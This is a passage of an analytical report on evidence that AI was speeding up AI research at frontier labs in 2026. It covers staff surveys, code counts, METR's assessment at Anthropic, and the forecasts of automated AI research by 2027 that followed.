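Despite the fourfold gain, Anthropic estimated in the system card for Mythos Preview that AI was making overall progress less than twice as fast, citing the limits of experiment compute. By its estimate, doubling the pace through labour uplift would take about ten times the uplift it had observed, or roughly 40. With Redwood Research's constants, an uplift of 5.3 would be enough. If the overall pace rises as a power of labour uplift, Anthropic's estimate implies an exponent of ln 2/ln 40, or about 0.19. A fourfold uplift then raises the overall pace by a factor of only 1.3, against Redwood Research's 1.75. Anthropic did not publish its calculation, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer, and even a perfectly accurate survey wouldn't settle the question.

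The card also contains some evidence that people overestimate AI's contributions at first. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic looked into these claims and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, and that some consisted of reliably carrying out a plan that a human had specified. In a separate survey of 18 staff, only one considered the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Respondents said its weaknesses included research taste, checking its own work, and managing a vague task for a week. AI was therefore helping least with the skills that seem most important for finding a missing insight.

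By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the September card for Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of 1.5 or more. Both statements are about the research as a whole, so they don't contradict much higher estimates from individual employees.

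### How the questions shape the answers

The 16 people who assessed Opus 4.6 also answered a question about replacing staff. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy for the model, so in its February 2026 Risk Report the company used the survey as its main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and that the resulting risk of catastrophe was very low.

In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the survey could not support the conclusion drawn from it. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%, so sixteen such answers would be compatible with any probability from zero to just under 50%.

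METR also objected to the survey's wording. Anthropic began the survey by telling staff that it was one of the main inputs for ruling a dangerous capability level in or out, and put the crucial question in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Five people initially answered above the minimum. Anthropic asked those five to clarify what they meant, but did not question anyone whose answer implied low risk. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR said this counted a missing response as a negative one.

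METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, based largely on evidence other than the survey. This included its own tests and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating a risky field of science. For future surveys, it recommended more respondents, neutral wording and an option for chances below 1%. It added that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing every researcher, for example by doing all the execution while people chose the direction.

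These flaws would make a model look less capable, while questions about speed tend to make it look more capable. In a larger survey between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI and how much more useful their work had become. The median answer for speed was 3 times, while three different questions about value gave medians from 1.4 to 2 times.

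The answers differ partly because people with AI take on tasks they would otherwise skip. In an example from METR, someone spends a tenth of the week on a website that would take thirty times as long by hand, and AI doesn't help with the rest of their work. The person's average speedup is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9, even if the website is worth almost nothing. METR guessed that Anthropic's staff might be reporting this kind of average, which would inflate their figures. It suggested asking managers about the value of their teams' work instead.

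The value questions also have problems. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have unusual views about AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, gave the lowest answers of any group. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

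Respondents put their value gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times for March 2027. The gain over working without AI thus rose from 0.3 to 1 in the past year, doubling about every seven months. At the rate they expected, it would take about twenty months to double again, a sharp slowdown that is contrary to the forecasts that extrapolate uplift. But the figure for March 2025 is a recollection, and the first trial suggests that people overestimated AI's help at the time, so the gain may have grown faster than respondents remember.

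### Counting merged code

The eightfold rise in merged code per contributor at Anthropic doesn't depend on anyone's impressions of their own speed. To convert it into labour uplift, Kwa needed an assumption about how coding combines with the rest of a researcher's job. The simplest is

U = M^β

Here U is labour uplift, M is the increase in code output, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = ½, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83. This assumes AI helps only with code. If AI also makes researchers' other work 1.3 times as fast, U rises to 3.22.

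Kwa then let σ, the elasticity of substitution, vary between coding and other work:

| σ | Coding uplift needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Labour uplift hardly changes with σ, because two effects offset each other. If other work is the bottleneck (a low σ), researchers spend less of their time coding, so they can produce eight times the code only if AI makes coding enormously faster. That speedup frees a lot of time for the other work. If more code can replace other work (a high σ), researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speedup is enough. The two effects balance best when M is e² (about 7.4), so the near-perfect balance at 8 is partly luck.

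Coding uplift ranges from 4 to 23 in the table, so an output count is a poor guide to it. Even the lowest value is twice the 2 that Kokotajlo used in his forecast. The table and the forecast can both be right only if a line of code is now worth much less than it used to be.

The main weakness of the method is that AI can make code wordier. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as wordy, its real output has risen only 4.4-fold. With this correction, a version of Kwa's model in which AI speeds up important code less than routine code gives a labour uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Without it, the same version gives 2.33 to 2.66. Kwa's overall estimate was about 2.5.

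His colleague Nate Rush, a co-author of the first trial, thought a bigger discount was plausible. If the code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold, and the formula gives a labour uplift of about 1.6. Rush also warned against drawing strong conclusions from any single measure. Kwa replied, in effect, that wordiness probably explains little of the later rise in code per person, which went from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after that. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of this period, and the newer models did not seem much wordier.

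A change in who counts as a contributor could also distort the average. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* by following the same employees over time, and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. By August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. People's attention had become the bottleneck, as even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. The company's output of code and text can therefore grow faster than its staff's ability to use it.

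Another approach is to estimate how long finished work would have taken without AI. Using transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Code, a coding agent, cut the time spent on tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. Epoch AI used language models to make similar estimates for 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An estimated 8% of contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 produced work that would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. METR and Epoch AI both treat their results as upper bounds, because without AI people would have built less or built it differently.

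### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies regularly publish how much of their AI research is done by AI. It included a chart of Anthropic's own research, divided by level of automation. Claude was leading about a quarter of the work, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).

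This figure measures automation, which is related to speed but not the same. In Davidson's growth model, automating 26% of research tasks would multiply research output by 1.35 to 2.5. The formula assumes that AI needs no human time for its share of the tasks and gives no help with the rest. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, since people still supervise the work Claude leads and use its help on their own. The share can also rise without any speedup if AI adds work that nobody would have done before.

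The chart is still useful for following the trend, as long as Anthropic's definition of leading stays the same. Mowshowitz shared Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that automation will plausibly be almost complete by the end of that year. The extrapolation holds only if the work that people still lead is not much harder to automate, which is doubtful if that work includes most of the decisions that need good taste. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators enough access to check its figures.

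### Levels and trends

The table sets the main figures side by side:

| Evidence | Closest speedup | Figure | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's second trial | Coding uplift | 1.04–1.22 | Too low |
| METR's survey, value questions | Labour uplift | 1.4–2 | Probably too high |
| METR's survey, speed question | Labour uplift | 3 | Too high |
| Anthropic's April survey | Labour uplift | About 4 | Probably too high |
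| Merged code, converted by Kwa | Labour uplift | About 2.5 | Too high if the code is wordy or unimportant, too low if AI also helps with other work |
| Informal reports from Anthropic | Labour uplift | About 12 | Probably too high |

None of this evidence measures the software multiplier, which is an input to the formula for the wait. Raising the labour uplift to the power of 0.55, Redwood Research's exponent, gives a multiplier of 1.2 for an uplift of 1.4, about 1.7 for Kwa's 2.5, and 3.9 for 12. The uplift of 12 applies to autumn 2026 and the other two to the first half of that year, so part of the difference may be real growth.

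Forecasters who extrapolate uplift care about growth as well as level. Lifland and colleagues accept that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that the trend remains informative unless the bias has grown considerably over time. Whether a constant bias cancels out depends on what is constant. The next table applies two kinds of bias to the reported figures:

| | Autumn 2025 | April 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
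|---|---|---|---|
| Reported uplift | 1.25 | 4 | 12 |
| True uplift if people triple the gain | 1.08 | 2 | 4.7 |
| True uplift if people overstate their speed by half | 0.83 | 2.7 | 8 |

If people always report three times their true gain, the true gain has the same doubling time as the reported one. If they instead overstate their speed by half, as in METR's first trial, AI was slowing them down at the start, and a negative gain has no doubling time. From April onward, the corrected doubling time is 3.4 months instead of 3.7, so the bias hardly matters by then.

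A growing bias is a more serious problem, because it makes the doubling time look too short. The bias may well have grown, since people take on more low-value tasks as coding gets easier, and Anthropic's surveys also reached different groups of people. The code counts are a partial check. Kwa's formula converts the quarterly increases of 2.5, 5.8 and 8 into labour uplifts of 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8, which means the gain doubles about every 3.6 months. This is close to the adjusted survey trend, but most of the growth came in a single quarter, when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. Low-value work could also inflate both measures. Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months lies between these figures and the seven months in METR's survey.

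## The measured acceleration of AI progress in 2026

Surveys and counts of merged code show how AI affects researchers. If research is going faster, the resulting models should also be improving faster than before. METR looked for this effect at Anthropic in autumn 2026. Its assessment, published on 5 November, led several forecasters to expect automated research much sooner.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

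Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff worked inside Anthropic for the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly to analyse the data.

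The data included benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. These scores matter because a new model can speed up the company's research before the public has access to it. METR dated each unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it. METR never tried the models itself, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that it neither requested nor received access to them.

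METR measured capability with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered evidence other than benchmarks, and most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said that a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

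Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the conclusion extends beyond them to more complex work.

### How solid the factor of two is

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also varied its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores alone are compatible with almost no acceleration.

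When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the drop might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The apparent acceleration could also be a single leap by Anthropic rather than a lasting change of pace. Mythos Preview scored far above the models before it. If that was a one-time gain, later models would start from a higher level but improve at the old rate, and a forecaster should not extrapolate the faster growth. Mowshowitz pointed out that the public models alone are compatible with a one-time gain. The newer unreleased models make it less plausible, because their scores continue to rise steeply after the leap. Including them raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

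In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) tested a mixture of the two explanations by having an AI model redraw METR's chart in several ways. dprkay found that a leap at Mythos also fits the data well if progress afterwards is 1.63 times as fast as before, or 1.69 times if the new model is allowed ten weeks to affect research. In these versions, the recent trend is 27 to 29 points a year, close to METR's 29, so most of the disagreement is about how fast Anthropic was improving earlier. Brinsa likewise noted that a slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it is.

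dprkay's best guess was that progress had been about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and had only recently reached twice the old pace. The error bars are wide enough that the apparent change could also be noise. The choice between these readings affects the forecast more than the difference between 1.6 and 1.9 suggests, because a speedup that is still growing will soon be larger than either.

### What caused the acceleration

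METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. It called this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI.

In interviews, one researcher said that some experiments had not been worth a day or two of coding, and that with AI's help people now test far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the acceleration. dprkay guessed that the number of researchers working on capabilities was growing by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year. But the earlier trend already included steady growth in staff, so hiring can explain an acceleration only if it sped up or if the new people were unusually good.

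Outsiders can examine the AECI chart, but they can check little of the argument that AI caused the acceleration. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted text, the redactions include the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks, and details of the non-AI factors. METR found no major bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't see which ones it considered or why it dismissed them.

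METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who had seen the company's data, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. His agreement gives some support to METR's reading of the evidence, but it is not an independent check.

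In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2, but its central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

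The distinction matters because a doubling of the pace of progress is a trigger in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, the policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

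### From overall pace to labour uplift

A doubled overall pace means that AI has made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra worked backwards from the pace in three steps.

Cotra began with algorithms, since AI labour does not directly make training compute grow faster. She estimated that algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. If algorithms normally account for a share s of progress, the required speedup is 1 + 1/s. This gives 2.5 with Redwood Research's share of two thirds, and 3 with the share of one half that AI 2027 used.

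Cotra then converted the software multiplier into a labour uplift. She assumed that labour and experiment compute are about equally important, so the multiplier is the square root of the uplift. Multipliers of 2.5 and 3 therefore require labour uplifts of 6.25 and 9. To allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it, she widened the multiplier's range to 2–3, which gives a labour uplift of 4–9.

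Finally, she adjusted for diminishing returns. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster, so keeping algorithms improving at the higher rate takes a growing uplift. A simple version of the effort-stock model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose people and chips alone would double research effort every year, and AI suddenly makes algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. To keep up that pace, research effort after t years has to be 2.5 × 2^(1.5t) times what it would have been without AI. Squaring this gives the labour uplift:

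6.25 × 8^t

The required uplift is 6.25 at the start of the faster pace, 10.5 after three months and almost 18 after six. Cotra's estimate of about 10, which she called very uncertain, corresponds to about three months at the faster pace in this example. If AI alone had doubled the pace for a full year, the required uplift would be 50, far more than the factor of about 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in October. The gap fits METR's view that other causes played a large part at first.

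The uplift implied by a given software multiplier also depends heavily on how much labour matters compared with experiment compute. For a multiplier of 2.5, Redwood Research's labour exponent of 0.55 gives an uplift of 5.3 before diminishing returns, and the other exponents it considered plausible give 3.7 to 21. Anthropic calculated in April that doubling the pace of progress would require an uplift of about 40. If labour matters more than Cotra assumed, METR's measurement could be right without researchers being ten times as fast.

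This disagreement has little bearing on the basic formula for the wait, which uses the software multiplier. An estimate based on staff surveys has to convert labour into software progress, but an estimate based on overall pace needs only the share of progress due to algorithms and the part of the acceleration due to AI. The next table applies METR's 80% to its central estimate and to the two figures it said would not have been surprising. The ranges come from assuming that algorithms account for two thirds or one half of progress:

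| Overall pace | Part due to AI | Software multiplier | Labour uplift before diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4–1.5 | 1.8–2.2 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.1–2.5 | 4.5–6.2 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 3.1–3.8 | 10–15 |

The second column raises the overall pace to the power of 0.8, which assumes that the causes' effects multiply. Taking 80% of the added speed instead would give 1.8 in the middle row, a small difference compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimates. The central software multiplier is a little over 2, far below the 5 that AI 2027 assigned to the superhuman coder, but AI has not yet fully automated coding.

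### Pretraining loss

Two weeks after METR's assessment, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which gave the loss of OpenAI's models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the company's own code. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

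Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to training compute, imply the opposite trend. As a model improves, reducing its loss by the same amount requires multiplying effective compute by a larger factor. If a company's effective compute grows at a constant percentage rate, its loss should therefore fall more and more slowly. If OpenAI's models still followed the same law, a sevenfold faster decline in loss would mean that the logarithm of effective compute was growing at least seven times as fast.

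That would be a far larger acceleration than METR found at Anthropic, but the two figures are hard to compare. Loss on one company's code can fall because the training data resembles that code more closely, and a single large training run can make the curve steep for a few months. Loss also reflects growth in compute, not just better algorithms. The loss figure is evidence of faster progress at a second company, but it does not show how much of that progress is due to AI.

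Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), included the loss curve for the company's models, which also falls over time. Kaplan explained that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. A company therefore can't lower its loss by using that stage to train for benchmarks, which makes loss a useful check on the AECI. But this also means that loss doesn't measure progress from reinforcement learning, including gains in some of the skills that make AI useful for research.

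### Time horizons

METR's update on time horizons, published on 20 November, is more ambiguous. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the best models had a 50% time horizon of about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization, these models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested, and they are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

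This pace is much faster than the old one of one doubling every seven months, but it was not new in late 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's previous revision of its tasks, had already estimated growth at about tenfold a year, which is also one doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable fraction of compute spending. By November, METR's figures showed neither that slowdown nor a further acceleration.

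dprkay noted that a steady rise in the AECI corresponds to a steady doubling of time horizons. If so, doubling the slope of the index should halve the doubling time, to around two months. The time-horizon data don't show this, which is a reason for caution about METR's larger finding. The data are not decisive, however, because they cover public models, while much of the evidence for acceleration at Anthropic comes from unreleased ones. A single doubling time fitted to more than a year of data can also hide a recent change.

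### What forecasters had expected

METR's central estimate was well above most earlier expectations. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz also wrote that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Earlier in the year, Redwood Research had considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI made the company's staff four times as fast across all their work. METR's central estimate implies an uplift at least that large by October, though with newer models.

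The gap is smaller at the low end of METR's range. If the overall pace has risen by a factor of only 1.3, AI accounts for a factor of about 1.2, which is within Greenblatt's range. The earlier expectations therefore look too low, but the assessment doesn't rule them out.

AI's effect on research also went from lagging the AI 2027 scenario to running ahead of it. When the scenario's authors graded its predictions for 2025, the ones about this effect scored worst. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of this below 4%.

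Mowshowitz was less surprised. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing fast internal progress for months, so forecasters who changed their minds dramatically after METR's assessment should have done so earlier. But the companies' statements are weaker evidence than an outside group's examination of their data, even if much of that examination remains secret.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast over three months, citing METR's assessment as part of the evidence. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics and other fields where computers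 can check the answers also influenced him.

### The forecasts for 2027

Lifland and colleagues published their revision on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment. They used several methods to estimate when a company would have a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):

| Method | Estimated arrival of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the growth of self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rising share of Anthropic's research done by AI | Late 2027 |
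| Extend the growth in how much uplift each point on the capabilities index adds, trusting staff reports | December 2027 |
| The same, assuming no meaningful automation a year ago | July 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson, if AI can keep accelerating its own progress without more chips | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

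Extending the labour uplift could give too late a date, because it ignores any further speedup from automation, or too early a date, because staff may overstate how much AI helps them. The taste extrapolation also assumes that progress continues at its recent pace. It predicts SAR in July or September, depending on whether the forecasters use fixed parameters or include uncertainty about them, and in both cases before the end of 2027.

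The earliest date comes from filtering the AI Futures Model. Lifland and colleagues discarded every simulation that did not match METR's estimate, without changing the model's equations or inputs. In the remaining runs, AI tends to have the research taste of a median human researcher already by September 2026, and automation then accelerates progress further. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May moved the date later, because it favours runs in which AI's contribution grows more slowly.

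This filtering is a sound way to learn from new data if the model includes roughly the right mechanism. But when a model gave less than 4% probability to what was observed, it may also be wrong in a way that the remaining runs share. Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations and reached no strong conclusions. Sherburn's test gives some support to the high level of taste in the filtered runs, but it did not cover one part of taste, skill at choosing research problems.

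The agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than the number of methods in the table suggests. Several methods rely on data from Anthropic, and METR's assessment was the largest influence on the group. If METR overestimated AI's contribution, several of the dates would move later.

Taking everything into account, all the forecasters now thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if companies did not deliberately slow down. Their estimates of the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

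Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the group had moved in the right direction but too far. He put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat under 50%, but said he would be surprised if nothing close to it arrived by the end of 2028. He warned against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, because small differences in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date considerably.

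### Does the acceleration feed itself?

The shortest forecasts depend on the speedup continuing to grow. Cotra argued that continued growth was a reasonable default, since better AI would help researchers produce still better AI, and that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separated this question from the date of full automation, updating strongly towards earlier automation of AI research but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion.

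He examined each step of the feedback loop separately. METR's findings suggested that each gain on the capabilities index adds much more research labour than he had thought. He found the evidence that this labour can replace experiment compute less convincing. The pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the view that extra labour barely helps. But a doubling is too small to reveal a bottleneck that limits research to several times today's pace.

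He also thought that automated researchers might have to wait for bigger training runs before many new algorithms became useful. METR found no major bottleneck over the next twelve months, which is slight evidence against this, but the redactions prevent outsiders from judging how strong that evidence is. He thought the final link, from research effort to better models, looked slightly stronger because some of the acceleration may have come from progress being easier than expected.

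Davidson concluded that the evidence favoured accelerating progress but did not settle the question. He said he was less bullish than the AI Futures Project. He expected full automation of AI research to make progress much faster than it is today, even without a self-sustaining acceleration.

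## How much the speedup shortens the wait for a missing insight

Nearly all measurements of faster research come from companies improving methods they already have. In the new-paradigm branch, AI would also have to speed up the search for an idea that nobody has found yet. The forecasting models handle such an idea in quite different ways, but they mostly treat it as a larger amount of ordinary progress.

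### Where each model puts the insight

In Davidson's growth model and in GATE, a forecaster can allow for a missing insight only by raising the compute requirement, which ordinary progress then eventually meets. In Davidson's model, full automation arrives six years later if the requirement is a thousand times higher. At the 13-fold yearly growth that newer estimates imply, effective compute grows a thousandfold in only 2.7 years, even without AI's help. Raising the requirement may be a fair way to treat an insight that reduces the compute needed for learning. It fails for an insight that no amount of computing power can replace, because in these models every new chip still brings human-level AI closer.

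In the gaps method behind AI 2027, Lifland and Jurkovic added a seventh gap for "unknown unknowns" to the six they had named. Lifland's median for it was 5.5 months of progress at the 2024 pace, with an 80% interval from 1 to 30 months. FutureSearch's interval reached almost five years. Lifland used a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), which leaves about a 1% chance that this gap takes more than ten years to overcome. Alexander's median wait for another advance the size of the transformer was nine years. The seventh gap therefore covers engineering surprises but very little of the new-paradigm branch.

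Making the entry larger would also postpone the speedup from AI, because the software multiplier in the simulation depends on the fraction of the distance covered. With Lifland's multipliers and the corrected formula, 42.5 months of gaps take about 28 calendar months, and any time added to the list shrinks by the same third. An insight that takes ten years at the 2024 pace would therefore delay the superhuman coder by 6.6 years. If the insight were needed only for the later stages, ten years of work at the human pace would take two calendar years at five times the speed.

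Forecasters using the AI Futures Model allow for missing pieces by adjusting its results. According to AI Futures Project, Lifland chose a later median than the model's in December 2025 and moved the late end of his 80% interval from 2062 to 2085. He was mainly allowing for mistakes in the model and a shortage of data, so it's unclear how much of the adjustment is for a missing insight. In August 2026, Halstead lowered the model's chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. But AI Futures Project reports that he also capped the time from the Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at ten, five or two years in three quarters of his simulations. He added the cap to account for automated chip design and production, but it also prevents a missing insight from extending that stage beyond the cap in those runs.

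None of these models includes a separate arrival rate for insights. In December 2025, Kokotajlo asked whether forecasters should treat new paradigms as a yearly chance of changing the slope of the time-horizon trend. A new method has probably changed the slope before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The 2025 takeoff forecast came closest to Kokotajlo's idea. It included a 30% chance of a scientific barrier that would take human researchers about five years to overcome, but that estimate is for the time needed to solve one problem and applies only after the superhuman coder exists.

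### An insight with a yearly chance of discovery

Suppose that researchers working at the human pace have a 5% chance per year of finding the missing insight, however long they have already looked. If they complete W human-pace years of research, the chance that they find it is

1 − e^(−0.05W)

Let stage one end after two years. In a decade, researchers without AI's help complete 10 human-pace years. If research goes twice as fast from year two, they complete 2 + 8 × 2 = 18, and at five times the speed they complete 42. The last column of the table also assumes that current methods have a 60% chance of producing human-level AI within the decade, and that in the other cases the insight produces it immediately. All of these inputs are illustrative:

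| Research speed after year two | Human-pace years in the decade | Chance of finding the insight | Median wait | Chance of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no speedup) | 10 | 39% | 13.9 years | 76% |
| 2 | 18 | 59% | 7.9 years | 84% |
| 5 | 42 | 88% | 4.4 years | 95% |
| 5, but for insights in only half the cases | 42 or 10 | 64% | 6.7 years | 85% |

The last row is for someone who expects research to go five times as fast but sees only an even chance that the speedup applies to finding insights. Averaging the speeds of 1 and 5 first would overstate the chance of finding the insight. A guaranteed speedup of 3 gives 73% rather than 64%, because each additional year of research adds less to that chance than the one before.

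A large speedup also makes it less important whether current methods are enough. If the probability that they are enough is 20% instead of 60%, the overall probability falls from 76% to 51% without a speedup, but only from 95% to 90% with a fivefold one. People who disagree strongly about language models can therefore have similar forecasts if they agree that the speedup will be large.

The constant 5% chance may overstate the speedup's effect, because it treats the insight's difficulty as known. If years of research fail, forecasters should suspect that the insight is harder to find than they thought. Lindy's law allows for this. Alexander's version for an advance the size of deep learning, applied to human-pace years, gives 38% without a speedup, almost the same as before, but only 53% at twice the speed and 72% at five times. These lower figures reflect the possibility that even 42 years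 of research would not find the insight.

The timing of the other steps has a smaller effect. If stage one ends after five years instead of two, the 88% falls to 78%. If the company needs two years to turn the insight into a working system, the 88% falls to 80%. Alexander expects this development to be quick. He says that companies spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and that they already have the computing power to train a new method at the size of the human brain.

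The yearly chance of finding the missing insight depends on how big the insight is. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* estimates that breakthroughs large enough to break the trend in AI, at least for software engineering, happen closer to once every ten years than once every couple of years. That is roughly a 10% chance of any such breakthrough each year, so a 5% chance of finding the missing insight would mean that half of these breakthroughs supply it. Smaller advances are more common, and Alexander lists three since 2017: the transformer, chatbots trained on human feedback, and reasoning models. At one every three years, researchers would have a 96% chance of finding an advance of that size within the decade even at the human pace, and the speedup would hardly affect the forecast.

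### Whether language models can find their successor

Kokotajlo expects automated research to close any real gaps in continual learning and data efficiency soon after it begins. He is confident partly because AI has overcome one supposed limit after another in the past ten years. He also expects companies to train models on far more varied tasks, many of them far longer than today's. He thought it quite plausible that such systems, once scaled up, could automate all or almost all of AI research, though in December 2025 he gave a 6% chance that human-level AI would not exist by 2050.

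Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, disagrees that automated research will lead to the new paradigm. In *Foom and Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he predicts, without arguing for it there, that language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever training or software companies add to them. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of learning algorithm, and considers the human cortex proof that one exists. The cortex consists of about a hundred million similar units, and the plan for the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome, yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets.

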